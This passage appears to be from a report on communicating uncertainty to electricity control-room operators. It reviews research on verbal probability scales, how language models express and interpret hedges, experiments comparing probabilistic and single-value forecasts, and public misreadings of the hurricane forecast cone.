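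Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 working avalanche forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one thought that "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes out of 100 would avalanche. This is probably because avalanches are rare, so even a 10% chance seems high to a forecaster.

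Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that people interpret a word such as "likely" as a higher probability when the event it describes is common. An operator might therefore take "a fault is likely" to mean 80% for a transformer that often trips and 30% for one that never has.

The severity of an event also affects how people interpret these words. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" go deaf, or "possibly" suffer from insomnia. People inferred a higher probability for deafness, partly because some thought the doctor was breaking bad news gently. An operator who hears that a blackout is "possible" may also suspect that the risk is being understated.

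### Standard vocabularies

One remedy is to fix the meaning of each word in advance. Kent first tried a chart with 11 grades, then cut it to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision, and he stopped trying to get everyone to use the same vocabulary.

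Official scales came later. The best known are the likelihood scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which applies to US intelligence agencies.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
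| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC's bands overlap. "Likely" means "at least 66%", so it includes everything that is "very likely". In ICD 203, each band starts where the previous one ends. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% at NATO and 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

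These differences could change an operator's decision. Suppose an operator redispatches when the chance of an overload exceeds 10%, and an advisory describes an overload as "very unlikely". On the IPCC scale, the chance is at most 10%, so the operator can wait. On the ICD 203 scale, it could be 15%, which would justify redispatch.

An operator who knows the right scale may still not have enough information to decide what to do. On the ICD 203 scale, a line is "very likely" to hold whether the probability is 85% or 92%. With the costs used earlier for redispatch, the operator should act at 85% but wait at 92%.

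### Do readers follow the scale?

Words such as "likely" mostly don't tell readers how probable something is, at least among the public. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how people interpret the IPCC's terms, and EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* sums up this and later tests. The probabilities people assigned to the terms often disagreed with the IPCC's table of definitions, and giving them the table helped only slightly. Readers also underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones.

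Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), found the same pull towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages. Printing the range beside the word brought readers closer to the IPCC's meaning. Even then, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told SciDev.Net that readers' own views about the climate may have influenced their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions.

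Numerical ranges help readers interpret probability words mainly when they appear in the same sentence. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 scale on 924 people online. When the sentence included the range, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", readers' answers agreed with the scale 66% of the time, compared with 32% without it. Ranges placed behind a link or in a pop-up helped little. A glossary in an operating manual would therefore probably do little to change how operators read the words on a screen.

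The range should also give both a lower and an upper bound. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, reviewed 89 studies and found that people understood ranges better when both bounds were shown. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow a range where the data allow it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". A narrower range is more useful to an operator with an action threshold because the threshold is less likely to fall inside it.

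These studies tested the public, students and some policymakers. Operators who use one scale every day, and see how often events called "likely" happen, might learn it much better. Nobody appears to have tested this in a control room.

### Words that point towards an action

If a power line has a 15% chance of overloading, a colleague could say "there's a small chance that the line will overload" or "the line is unlikely to overload". Both are accurate, but the first draws attention to the overload and the second to the line staying within its limits. Psychologists call this property of a phrase its directionality.

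Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people to complete sentences containing phrases about probability. People tended to add reasons why the event would happen after a positive phrase such as "it is possible", and reasons why it would not after a negative phrase such as "it is doubtful".

In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun showed that a phrase's direction also affects decisions. They asked students whether a friend with migraine should try a new treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help, others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, and others that the chance was about 30–35%. About nine in ten recommended the treatment after reading the positive phrase, but only about a third did after reading the negative one, even though people assigned the two phrases similar probabilities. The share who recommended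 it after reading the percentages was in between.

A scale such as the IPCC's can't correct this, because it defines only the probability each word stands for. On both official scales the word for low probabilities is "unlikely", which has a negative direction. The word is a poor choice for rare but damaging events, because the probability of an "unlikely" overload can be well above the action threshold and still sound like a reason to do nothing. Percentages can also influence a decision through their wording, since "85% likely to hold" sounds more reassuring than "15% likely to overload". But an operator can get from one percentage to the other by subtraction, and has no similar way to convert "unlikely" into "a small chance".

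### The case for words

People who give advice usually prefer to state probabilities in words, and they have some good reasons, but people who receive advice tend to prefer numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this the preference paradox.

Control rooms do much of their business by telephone and radio, and operators could state probabilities as numbers there, as they already do with voltages and megawatts. Words are quick and natural to say, while numbers are easy to mishear, and confusing "fifteen" with "fifty" could cause an unnecessary redispatch. North American reliability rules already require the receiver of a spoken operating instruction to repeat it back, and the same habit would work for probabilities.

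A short code could also express probability. World Meteorological Organization guidelines by Gill, Rubiera and colleagues (2008) describe a scale W. E. Cooke proposed in 1906, in which weather forecasters would put a digit from 1 to 5 after each statement, as in "Warm inland (4)". A 4 meant that the forecaster might be wrong about one time in ten, and a 3 about four times in ten. A digit takes no longer to say than "probably", and a utility can check it against outcomes.

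In an emergency, any statement of uncertainty may slow the response. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) warns that adding uncertainty to a tornado or flash-flood warning might confuse people and delay life-saving action. It also notes that people who have seen warnings fail will estimate the uncertainty themselves, and may be far off. The report therefore favours including at least some consistent information about confidence.

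The best argument for words is that sometimes no number is justified. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". A figure of "12%" for an unfamiliar kind of storm gives a false impression of knowledge. But "possible" could mean either that the chance is low or that nobody knows it, and the operator should respond differently to each. A wide range, such as 5–40%, is clearer if the forecaster can defend one. Otherwise the advisory can state that no reliable probability exists and give the reason.

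### Do language models use these words as people do?

Language models express uncertainty in ordinary words, usually without an official scale that links those words to probabilities. If an assistant writes that a breaker has "probably" failed, the operator may wonder whether the word implies the same probability as it would coming from a person.

On average, words such as "likely" roughly indicate how probable something is. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for most of them, though generally a little higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.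 A few models were so inconsistent that when they converted a number into a word and back, the result was no better than chance.

Earlier models seem to have differed more from people in how they interpret these phrases. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from those of 123 surveyed people for 12 of 17 phrases. For "likely", the median estimates were 15 points apart. The two studies used different human data, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly.

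A model may also change the strength of someone else's hedge. Belem and colleagues gave ten models statements such as "Maria believes it is likely that…" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Six of the better models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower when Maria's claim was false than when it was true, although her hedge was the same. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

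ChatGPT also changed the strength of probability words when it wrote headlines in June 2024. When a passage said scientists thought it "probable" that humans are the main driver of climate change, the headline said they "conclude" this. When the passage used "probable" for a link between vaccines and autism, the headline said "suggests". Such changes may be welcome in a news summary when they correct a false claim, but they are risky in a control room. An assistant that condenses a weather office's "icing is possible" for the next shift could strengthen or weaken the warning without anyone noticing. The safest design copies the original phrase and any number exactly.

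A model can interpret "likely" as people do and still use the word for answers that are usually wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 expressions and used them to convert hedges by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

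Duan and colleagues then gave each phrase its own number, based on how often a model was right when it used that phrase. Recalibrating the phrases this way improved the results. A utility could do the same by collecting a few hundred answers in which its assistant wrote "probably". If 70% of them were right, the screen could show "70%" next to the word.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that how often a model was right when it used a given phrase was fairly stable on questions like those used to measure it, but not on different ones. A figure measured on questions about switching procedures may therefore be wrong for questions about relay faults. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (November 2026) still describes models' hedges as often miscalibrated.

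### How readers take a model's hedges

Small changes in wording can have large effects on readers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's". Few writers would expect replacing "sure" with "certain" to matter so much. These percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgements.

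*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges reduce over-reliance on AI. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw AI answers, half of which were right. For one of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but…". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

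First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. General hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant overall.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, none hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer not hedged | 92.2% | 43.6% |
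| First-person group, answer hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answer not hedged | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answer hedged | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges helped when the AI was wrong and did some harm when it was right. They helped overall because this AI was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, hedges lowered scores by 3 points when the AI was right and raised them by 8.4 when it was wrong. At those rates, hedging at random helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a standard disclaimer on every answer would do more harm than good for a tool that is right nine times out of ten.

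First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends these hedges but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users.

A hedge is more useful if it appears when the model is less certain. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. The study's 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. They did not see the models' internal confidence, which the study calculated from word probabilities. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the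 time. When participants read the models' normal explanations, their confidence was higher for the right one only about 59–60% of the time.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long versions typically had between 64 and 115 words, while the shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and a hedge. Operators may therefore trust an assistant more than its accuracy justifies if it writes a full paragraph about every alarm.

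Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write each explanation with low, medium or high confidence. When they analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that software should choose the hedge from a measured confidence score, rather than leave the wording to the model.

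However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. An operator who doubts an assistant can often check a measurement, run a simulation or call a colleague, so hearing "I'm not sure" when the assistant's confidence is low could be more useful in a control room than it was in this experiment.

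## Do people decide better with probabilities than with a single forecast?

In most experiments, people decide better with probabilities than with a single forecast, but the gain is moderate and nearly all the participants have been students or members of the public. Researchers usually give everyone the same forecasts and costs, but tell only some people how uncertain each forecast is. They then compare the two groups' decisions.

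### Salting roads before a frost

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), 51 students at Pennsylvania State University ran an imaginary road-maintenance company. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads, which cost 1,000 tokens. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a penalty that ranged from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday. The action threshold, the chance of freezing above which salting saved tokens on average, therefore ranged from 50% on a Saturday to 10% on a Wednesday. Each student played three games of 30 nights and received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left in one game, chosen at random.

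One group saw only the forecast temperature and knew that forecasts were typically off by about 2°F. A second group also saw the likely error for each night, and a third saw this error and the probability of freezing. Roulston and colleagues judged each decision by its average result over all possible temperatures, to remove the effect of luck. On this measure, the first group earned 14,180 tokens a game, the second 15,590 and the third 15,840. The second and third groups also took about 30% less risk, measured by the variance of their profits. Showing the probability of freezing as well as the nightly error made no significant difference.

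The three groups' actual profits were almost identical, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. Even 90 nights were too few to separate the benefit of better decisions from chance. Uncertainty information also matters only on nights when the decision is close. A student who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have made a different choice from a perfect player on only 11 of the 90 nights. A control room that tried probabilities for a few months could easily see no financial benefit, even if its operators were deciding better.

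*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes larger versions of this task, which LeClerc ran with Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington. In the first experiment, 304 psychology students made decisions for 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was $6,000, so the action threshold was about 17%. Some students saw only a temperature. Others also saw a percentage ("a 20% chance"), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a recommendation from a computer that applied the correct threshold.

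The table shows results for the 150 students who received the more accurate forecasts first. The last two columns cover nights when the chance of freezing was just below or just above the threshold.

| Shown with the temperature | Cost above the best strategy, per night | Salted needlessly (10–16% chance) | Failed to salt (17–23% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
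| Frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% |

Showing probabilities as percentages cut the avoidable cost by about a third, but the total cost fell by only about 8% because even the best strategy cost about $960 a night. People did significantly better with percentages or frequencies than with the temperature alone, but the recommendation brought no significant improvement.

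Percentages also helped when the forecasts got worse. When LeClerc doubled the forecast errors, the avoidable cost rose from $140 to $521 for students who saw only temperatures, and from $91 to $355 for those who saw percentages. However, percentages did not help students who received the poor forecasts first, even after the forecasts improved. A utility may therefore do better to introduce a probabilistic tool when its forecasts are reliable than in the middle of a difficult season.

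### The flood-gate game

In the best-known experiment with professionals, Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013, *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*) analysed the choices of 98 people at a conference session on flood forecasting, including forecasters, water managers, scientists and students. Each player started with 30,000 tokens and had to protect a town. Opening a gate would flood nearby farmland and cost 2,000 tokens in compensation. If the gate stayed closed and the river rose above 3.9 metres, the player paid a fine of 7,000 tokens. Opening the gate was therefore worthwhile when the chance of a flood was above 29%.

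In the first game, players made six decisions using the forecast water level, its likely error and the probability of a flood. They then played the same six cases in a different order, seeing only the water level in the first four rounds, and the level and its likely error in the last two. On average, players finished the second game with 3,000 fewer tokens than the first. Of the 98 players, 72 did worse in the second game, 14 did better and 12 did the same.

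Without probabilities, players paid to prevent unlikely floods. In one case, the forecast river level was 3.81 metres, close to the flood level, but the chance of a flood was only 10%. Only 6% of players opened the gate to prevent a flood when they knew this probability, compared with 83% when they saw only the water level. Judged by the stated probabilities, most players made the right choice in all six cases in the first game and in four of the six in the second.

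The order of the games probably explains some of this difference. Everyone played with probabilities first, and the second game began with a flood that caught 86 of the 98 players unprepared. The 3.81-metre forecast came next, and 72 of those 86 opened the gate. They may have been reacting to the flood as well as to the missing probability. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the road-salting experiments, which compared separate groups.

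Ramos and colleagues also counted a decision as optimal only if it turned out well. The second game began with a flood that had a 20% probability. Leaving the gate closed was the better choice, because it would lose 1,400 tokens on average, while opening it would cost 2,000 for certain. Scoring that choice as a mistake because the flood happened is outcome bias.

### Can people understand probabilities?

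*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a review of 327 studies, concludes that average people can use suitably presented probabilities and generally make better decisions with them. A journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, appeared in 2022. Forecasters often keep probabilities from the public because they expect confusion, and the review is the most thorough test of that belief.

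The review's figure of 327 includes studies of words, number formats and graphics, so it makes the evidence for better decisions look stronger than it is. The 2020 report cites 15 studies for the claim that people decide better, trust forecasts more or understand them better with probabilities, and Joslyn is an author of at least eight. The finding is consistent, but it relies heavily on one research group and on tasks like road salting.

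Ripberger and colleagues also graded the quality of the studies. Research on whether people understand and use probabilities scored well. Research on number formats often used well-designed experiments, but the participants rarely represented the general population. The fewest studies dealt with how different kinds of people respond to probabilities, the question that matters most for operators.

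*Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), an evidence review for the Met Office, came to the same conclusion. In one experiment it describes, from Roulston and Kaplan's *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty* (2009), students chose the more likely of two temperature events. They were right 68.5% of the time with single-value forecasts and 85.2% with uncertainty ranges. The improvement was about the same for students of business, science and the humanities. A benefit also appeared outside universities. In an online game with more than 8,000 players, those who saw a numerical chance of rain decided better on average than those who saw only a weather symbol.

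A broader and more recent review, *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), drew on earlier reviews of risk communication in any field. It found that most were about health and that North American and European studies dominated. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that the benefits of numbers do not depend on higher education.

People can, however, benefit from a probability without knowing the best way to use it. When LeClerc asked the students how they had decided, only two of the 155 who had seen percentages or frequencies mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Those who named a percentage at which they salted gave 31% on average, almost twice the correct threshold. The numbers helped these students tell risky nights from safe ones, but not work out how high the risk had to be for salting to be worth its cost. Operators could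 make the same mistake, and software that has the cost figures could display the threshold next to the forecast.

People who get a single-value forecast without a probability still estimate the uncertainty themselves, and their estimate is often worse than the forecaster's. Many students who saw only temperatures chose to salt when the forecast was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, because they expected the forecast to be wrong sometimes. In the online game, players who saw only a rain symbol overestimated the chance of rain.

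### How people misread a percentage

A "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that it rains on about 30% of the days with that forecast. Some people think it means rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. They misunderstand the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage counts. Allan Murphy and colleagues concluded in 1980 that people understand "30%" well enough but not which event it describes. One remedy is to add that it will rain on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. In another study that Ripberger and colleagues cite, the vast majority of people chose the right meaning when that meaning was worded as the share of simulations that predict rain.

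The same ambiguity could mislead an operator who reads "5% chance of overload, 17:00–23:00". If 5% is the chance for the whole evening, it is below the 10% threshold in the earlier redispatch example. If it is the chance for each of the six hours, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one overload is about 26% and redispatch would be justified. The advisory should therefore name the line, the period and the event, as in "a 5% chance that this line exceeds its limit at least once between 17:00 and 23:00". Operators may still misjudge when an overload is likely, because two studies in the review found that both experts and non-experts thought an event more likely towards the end of a forecast period.

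People also tend to treat small probabilities as zero. This may explain the odd result in LeClerc's table, where students who saw percentages failed to salt more often than the others when the chance of freezing was 17–23%. A one-in-five chance sounds low, and on most such nights it didn't freeze. These mistakes cost little, because not salting at 20% costs $1,200 on average, only $200 more than salting. They cost far more where the possible loss is very large. With an action threshold of 1%, an operator who treats a 5% chance as zero will lose, on average, five times the cost of the precaution.

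Comparing a small probability with the normal risk can draw attention to it. LeClerc tested this with 294 students, who could buy a special treatment against a rare plunge below 0°F. Some saw the probability of the plunge, such as 17%. Others read that the odds were six times greater than on a typical winter night. Students who saw the comparison bought the special treatment more often on the critical night, but on other nights they made worse decisions than those who saw probabilities. An operator who knows that tonight's risk is unusually high still needs the probability itself to compare with the threshold.

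When a forecast uses words such as "possibly", people may also confuse how likely an event is with how bad it would be. A percentage avoids this problem, though Ripberger and colleagues rate the research on it as weak.

The Met Office bases its yellow, amber and red warnings on both likelihood and severity but does not give the public the probability, according to *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023). An amber alert on a control-room screen could likewise mean either a probable small overload or an unlikely blackout. Operators need to prepare differently for each, so the screen should show the probability and the consequence separately.

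### Frequencies or percentages?

Some experts on risk communication recommend frequencies, such as "20 out of 100", over percentages, especially in medicine. In weather forecasting, the choice seems to matter little. The two formats did about equally well in LeClerc's experiment, and Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either. In one study they reviewed, frequencies appeared to reduce errors, but the advantage largely disappeared once the percentages had an equally clear reference class. Frequencies may therefore help because wording such as "20 out of 100 days like this" makes clear which days the probability refers to.

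The form of a frequency can also change how large a risk feels. Pregnant women in one study perceived the same risk as higher when it was written as "1 in X" than when both numbers in the ratio were larger, although they understood both forms equally well. Operators comparing "1 in 8" with "1 in 12" might also briefly mistake "1 in 12" for the larger risk.

*Communication and Dissemination of Probabilistic Flood Forecasts*, a British literature review, concluded from limited research that percentages and frequencies convey the forecaster's message best. Most people prefer percentages. In a small study of British students, 90% liked them and 33% liked frequencies. People interviewed by the Met Office found "1 in 10" long-winded, and some thought a figure such as 73% suggested too much precision. Percentages also suit operators better because they are shorter and easier to compare with a threshold.

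### A probability, a recommendation or both

A computer can calculate the threshold and recommend what to do. But in LeClerc's first experiment, students who received only recommendations did no better than those who had only the temperature, even though the advice was the best available. They followed it for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

The computer's advice was right in the long run but often looked wrong the next morning. With accurate forecasts, it recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature fell below freezing on only 17 of them. Students who did not see the probabilities could not tell a sensible precaution from a bad forecast.

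LeClerc then tried explaining the advice to another group of students. Some read how the computer calculated the threshold, and others read why following its advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly raised trust or lowered costs. Advice did reduce mistakes on nights close to the threshold, from 41% to 35%, but these mistakes were cheap, so it saved little money.

In the third experiment, students received both a recommendation and a probability. Their average cost was $1,034 a night when the probability was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only temperatures. LeClerc concluded that the combination worked best. However, no group in this experiment saw only probabilities, so the whole improvement could have come from the probabilities. The evidence supports adding a probability to a recommendation,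 but does not show that people who already have the probability benefit from a recommendation.

A recommendation can also be wrong because its designer chose the wrong threshold. In a further experiment on false alarms, LeClerc set the computer's threshold at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, when 20% was correct. A student who obeyed the 40% version would have lost $1,137.50 a night on average, compared with $920 for the 20% version. Students made worse decisions when the threshold was too low or too high. Adding a probability did more to make them follow the advice than reducing false alarms did.

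A probability can help people notice when advice does not suit their costs, but they may still defer to it. Mylne describes an experiment by Mu and colleagues (2018) that used the Met Office's coloured warnings. People decided better when they saw the likelihood and impact as well as the colour, but they still gave the colour more weight. An operator could similarly focus on a large "REDISPATCH" label and overlook the 4% probability beside it.

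### From students to operators

Professionals also differ in when they would act. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of German emergency managers on how likely a storm would have to be before they began preparations. About 30% of them chose a probability of 50% and about 35% chose 70%, so no single warning threshold could suit both groups.

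The wording of a choice can influence even trained professionals. Ripberger and colleagues describe a study in which nearly two-thirds of emergency managers avoided risk when the message described the options as gains, and fewer did when it described them as losses. Operators would probably judge costs better than students, and they can check a forecast against measurements or a simulation. However, these experiments haven't shown whether such knowledge increases or reduces the benefit of probabilities.

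The tasks were also easier than control-room work. The road-salting forecasts were calibrated by design, the costs were fixed and known, and students learned the outcome after every decision. Frost was common enough for them to learn from experience, with an average probability of about 25% even in LeClerc's more accurate set of forecasts. Serious grid failures are too rare for operators to learn this way.

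Participants were under only mild time pressure. The students in Roulston's study made 90 decisions in less than 90 minutes, and Ramos and colleagues fitted 12 decisions and an explanation of the rules into 15 minutes. People can therefore use a simple probability in about a minute, which is fast enough for redispatch or next-day planning. None of these experiments tested whether a percentage helps or hinders during an alarm flood, when an operator has only seconds for each alarm.

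## What do people misread in cones, bands and other pictures of uncertainty?

A graph can show an operator how uncertainty changes over an evening or across a region, which a single percentage can't. But people often mistake the edge of a shaded area for the limit of the danger, its width for the size of the event, and the middle line for what will happen. Researchers have studied these mistakes most closely in the "cone of uncertainty", the map that Americans see when a hurricane approaches.

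### How forecasters draw the hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts where a storm's centre will be at eight times over the next five days. It draws a circle around each position and shades the area the circles sweep out to form a cone. The cone widens because forecasts get worse further ahead. According to the *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is sized to contain two-thirds of the Center's errors when forecasting that far ahead over the past five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours to 200 nautical miles (370 km) at five days.

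At any given forecast time, the storm's centre should therefore have about a one-in-three chance of being outside its circle. The National Hurricane Center (2024) estimated that the whole five-day track stays inside the cone about 60–70% of the time. PreventionWeb describes the two-thirds chance of the centre being inside each circle as a compromise between a cone that is too narrow and one that is too broad.

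The two-thirds chance applies to the cone as a whole, which is about 740 km wide at five days. The chance that the storm's centre will pass over any particular town inside it is much smaller. Even specialists can confuse the two. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (2017), Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr write that locations inside the cone have a 66% likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre.

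A hurricane forecast cone does not show the size of the storm. The National Hurricane Center warns in its *NHC Tropical Cyclone Graphical Product Descriptions* that a storm's effects can span hundreds of miles and that dangerous winds can extend well beyond the shaded area.

The cone also doesn't show how confident forecasters are in a particular forecast. Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same set of circles, whether the models' predicted paths are close together or far apart. The fixed 140 MW margin in the earlier wind-power example had the same weakness. The circles shrink as forecasts improve, so the National Hurricane Center made the Atlantic cone about 4–8% smaller in 2026 than in 2025. Hurricanes have not become smaller, but people who mistake the cone for the danger zone may conclude that more of the coast is safe.

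The 2026 version has one shade for all five days and marks inland as well as coastal warnings. During the season, the National Hurricane Center also tested a cone made of ellipses, which separate errors in a storm's speed from errors in its direction. The axes of each ellipse come from the 90th percentile of these errors, and the Center expects the storm's centre to stay inside 90% of the time. That may be too optimistic. If the axes equal the two percentiles, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the share inside is

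1 − e^(−1.645²/2) ≈ 74%.

The share is below 90% because a storm can leave the ellipse through moderate errors in speed and direction together.

The Center also publishes a map showing the probability that winds will reach a certain strength at each place. Another map shows the time before which storm-force winds have at most a 1-in-10 chance of arriving. A utility deciding when to bring in its repair crews would learn more from these maps than from the cone.

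### Hurricane Charley and the thin black line

*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) examines how people used the cone in 2004, when four hurricanes struck the state. A thin black line along the middle of the cone marked the forecast track. For more than a day, the line for Hurricane Charley ran to Tampa Bay. At 2 pm on 13 August, forecasters moved it about 100 miles south. Less than two hours later, the storm hit Punta Gorda, in Charlotte County, with winds of 145 mph. The county had been inside the cone for four days, and the director of the National Hurricane Center called the forecast a very good one.

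In a later government survey, 53% of people in the most exposed zones around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar zones on the southwest coast, which includes Charlotte County. About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if Hurricane Charley had seemed likely to hit them directly. This suggests that many people followed the forecast track line and ignored the cone around it. Broad and colleagues do not treat the survey as proof, because official orders, transport and past experience also affect who leaves.

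When the US weather service asked for comments on removing the line, the obvious remedy, 540 of 962 respondents preferred the original map. Another 201 chose a version with only circles, and 121 chose one with dots but no line. One person mentally connected the dots anyway. Others thought the alternatives showed a bigger cone, although it was the same size in all three maps.

These respondents were volunteers, and preference is a poor guide to understanding. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) describes a study in which people's sense of how well they understood a graph was almost unrelated to how well they did. Asking operators which display they like best therefore doesn't show a utility whether they can read it.

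The misreadings were still common 15 years after Charley. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 online survey of 2,847 Florida residents, in which 44% thought the map showed the size of the storm. When asked about the cone itself, 48% thought no damage was predicted outside it, and 48% thought it contained every possible path of the storm's centre.

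These figures probably mix false beliefs with guesses. The questions were true-or-false, so people who guessed would have been wrong about half the time. More respondents were "most worried" about the letter for a tropical depression, the weakest kind of storm, than about the letter for a major hurricane, which suggests some answered carelessly. The survey is better evidence that people don't know what the cone means than that half of them hold a particular wrong belief. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly, and about 6% would have done so if everyone had guessed.

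### Cones compared with sets of tracks

Forecasters can draw many possible storm tracks instead of a cone. In an experiment that Padilla and colleagues summarise, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed people one of five displays: three kinds of cone, a single track or a set of tracks. According to Padilla's seminar slides, people rated the damage an oil rig would suffer on a scale from 1 to 7. People who saw a cone expected more damage to rigs the storm would reach later, while people who saw a set of tracks expected less. Expecting less makes more sense, because the tracks spread out and any one rig becomes less likely to be hit.

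Padilla and colleagues then tested whether people read the widening cone as a growing storm. They asked 182 University of Utah students to assume that the storm hit a rig and to judge either the storm's size or its wind speed at that point. At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone increased their size estimates by 0.69 of a step more on a nine-step scale than students who saw tracks. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group said the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of the track group.

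The tracks also misled students, who judged the storm to be weaker where the lines were further apart, although the instructions told them to assume a direct hit. Both displays are meant mainly to show that forecasters are less certain about the later path, but only 53% of those who saw tracks and 39% of those who saw the cone recognised this.

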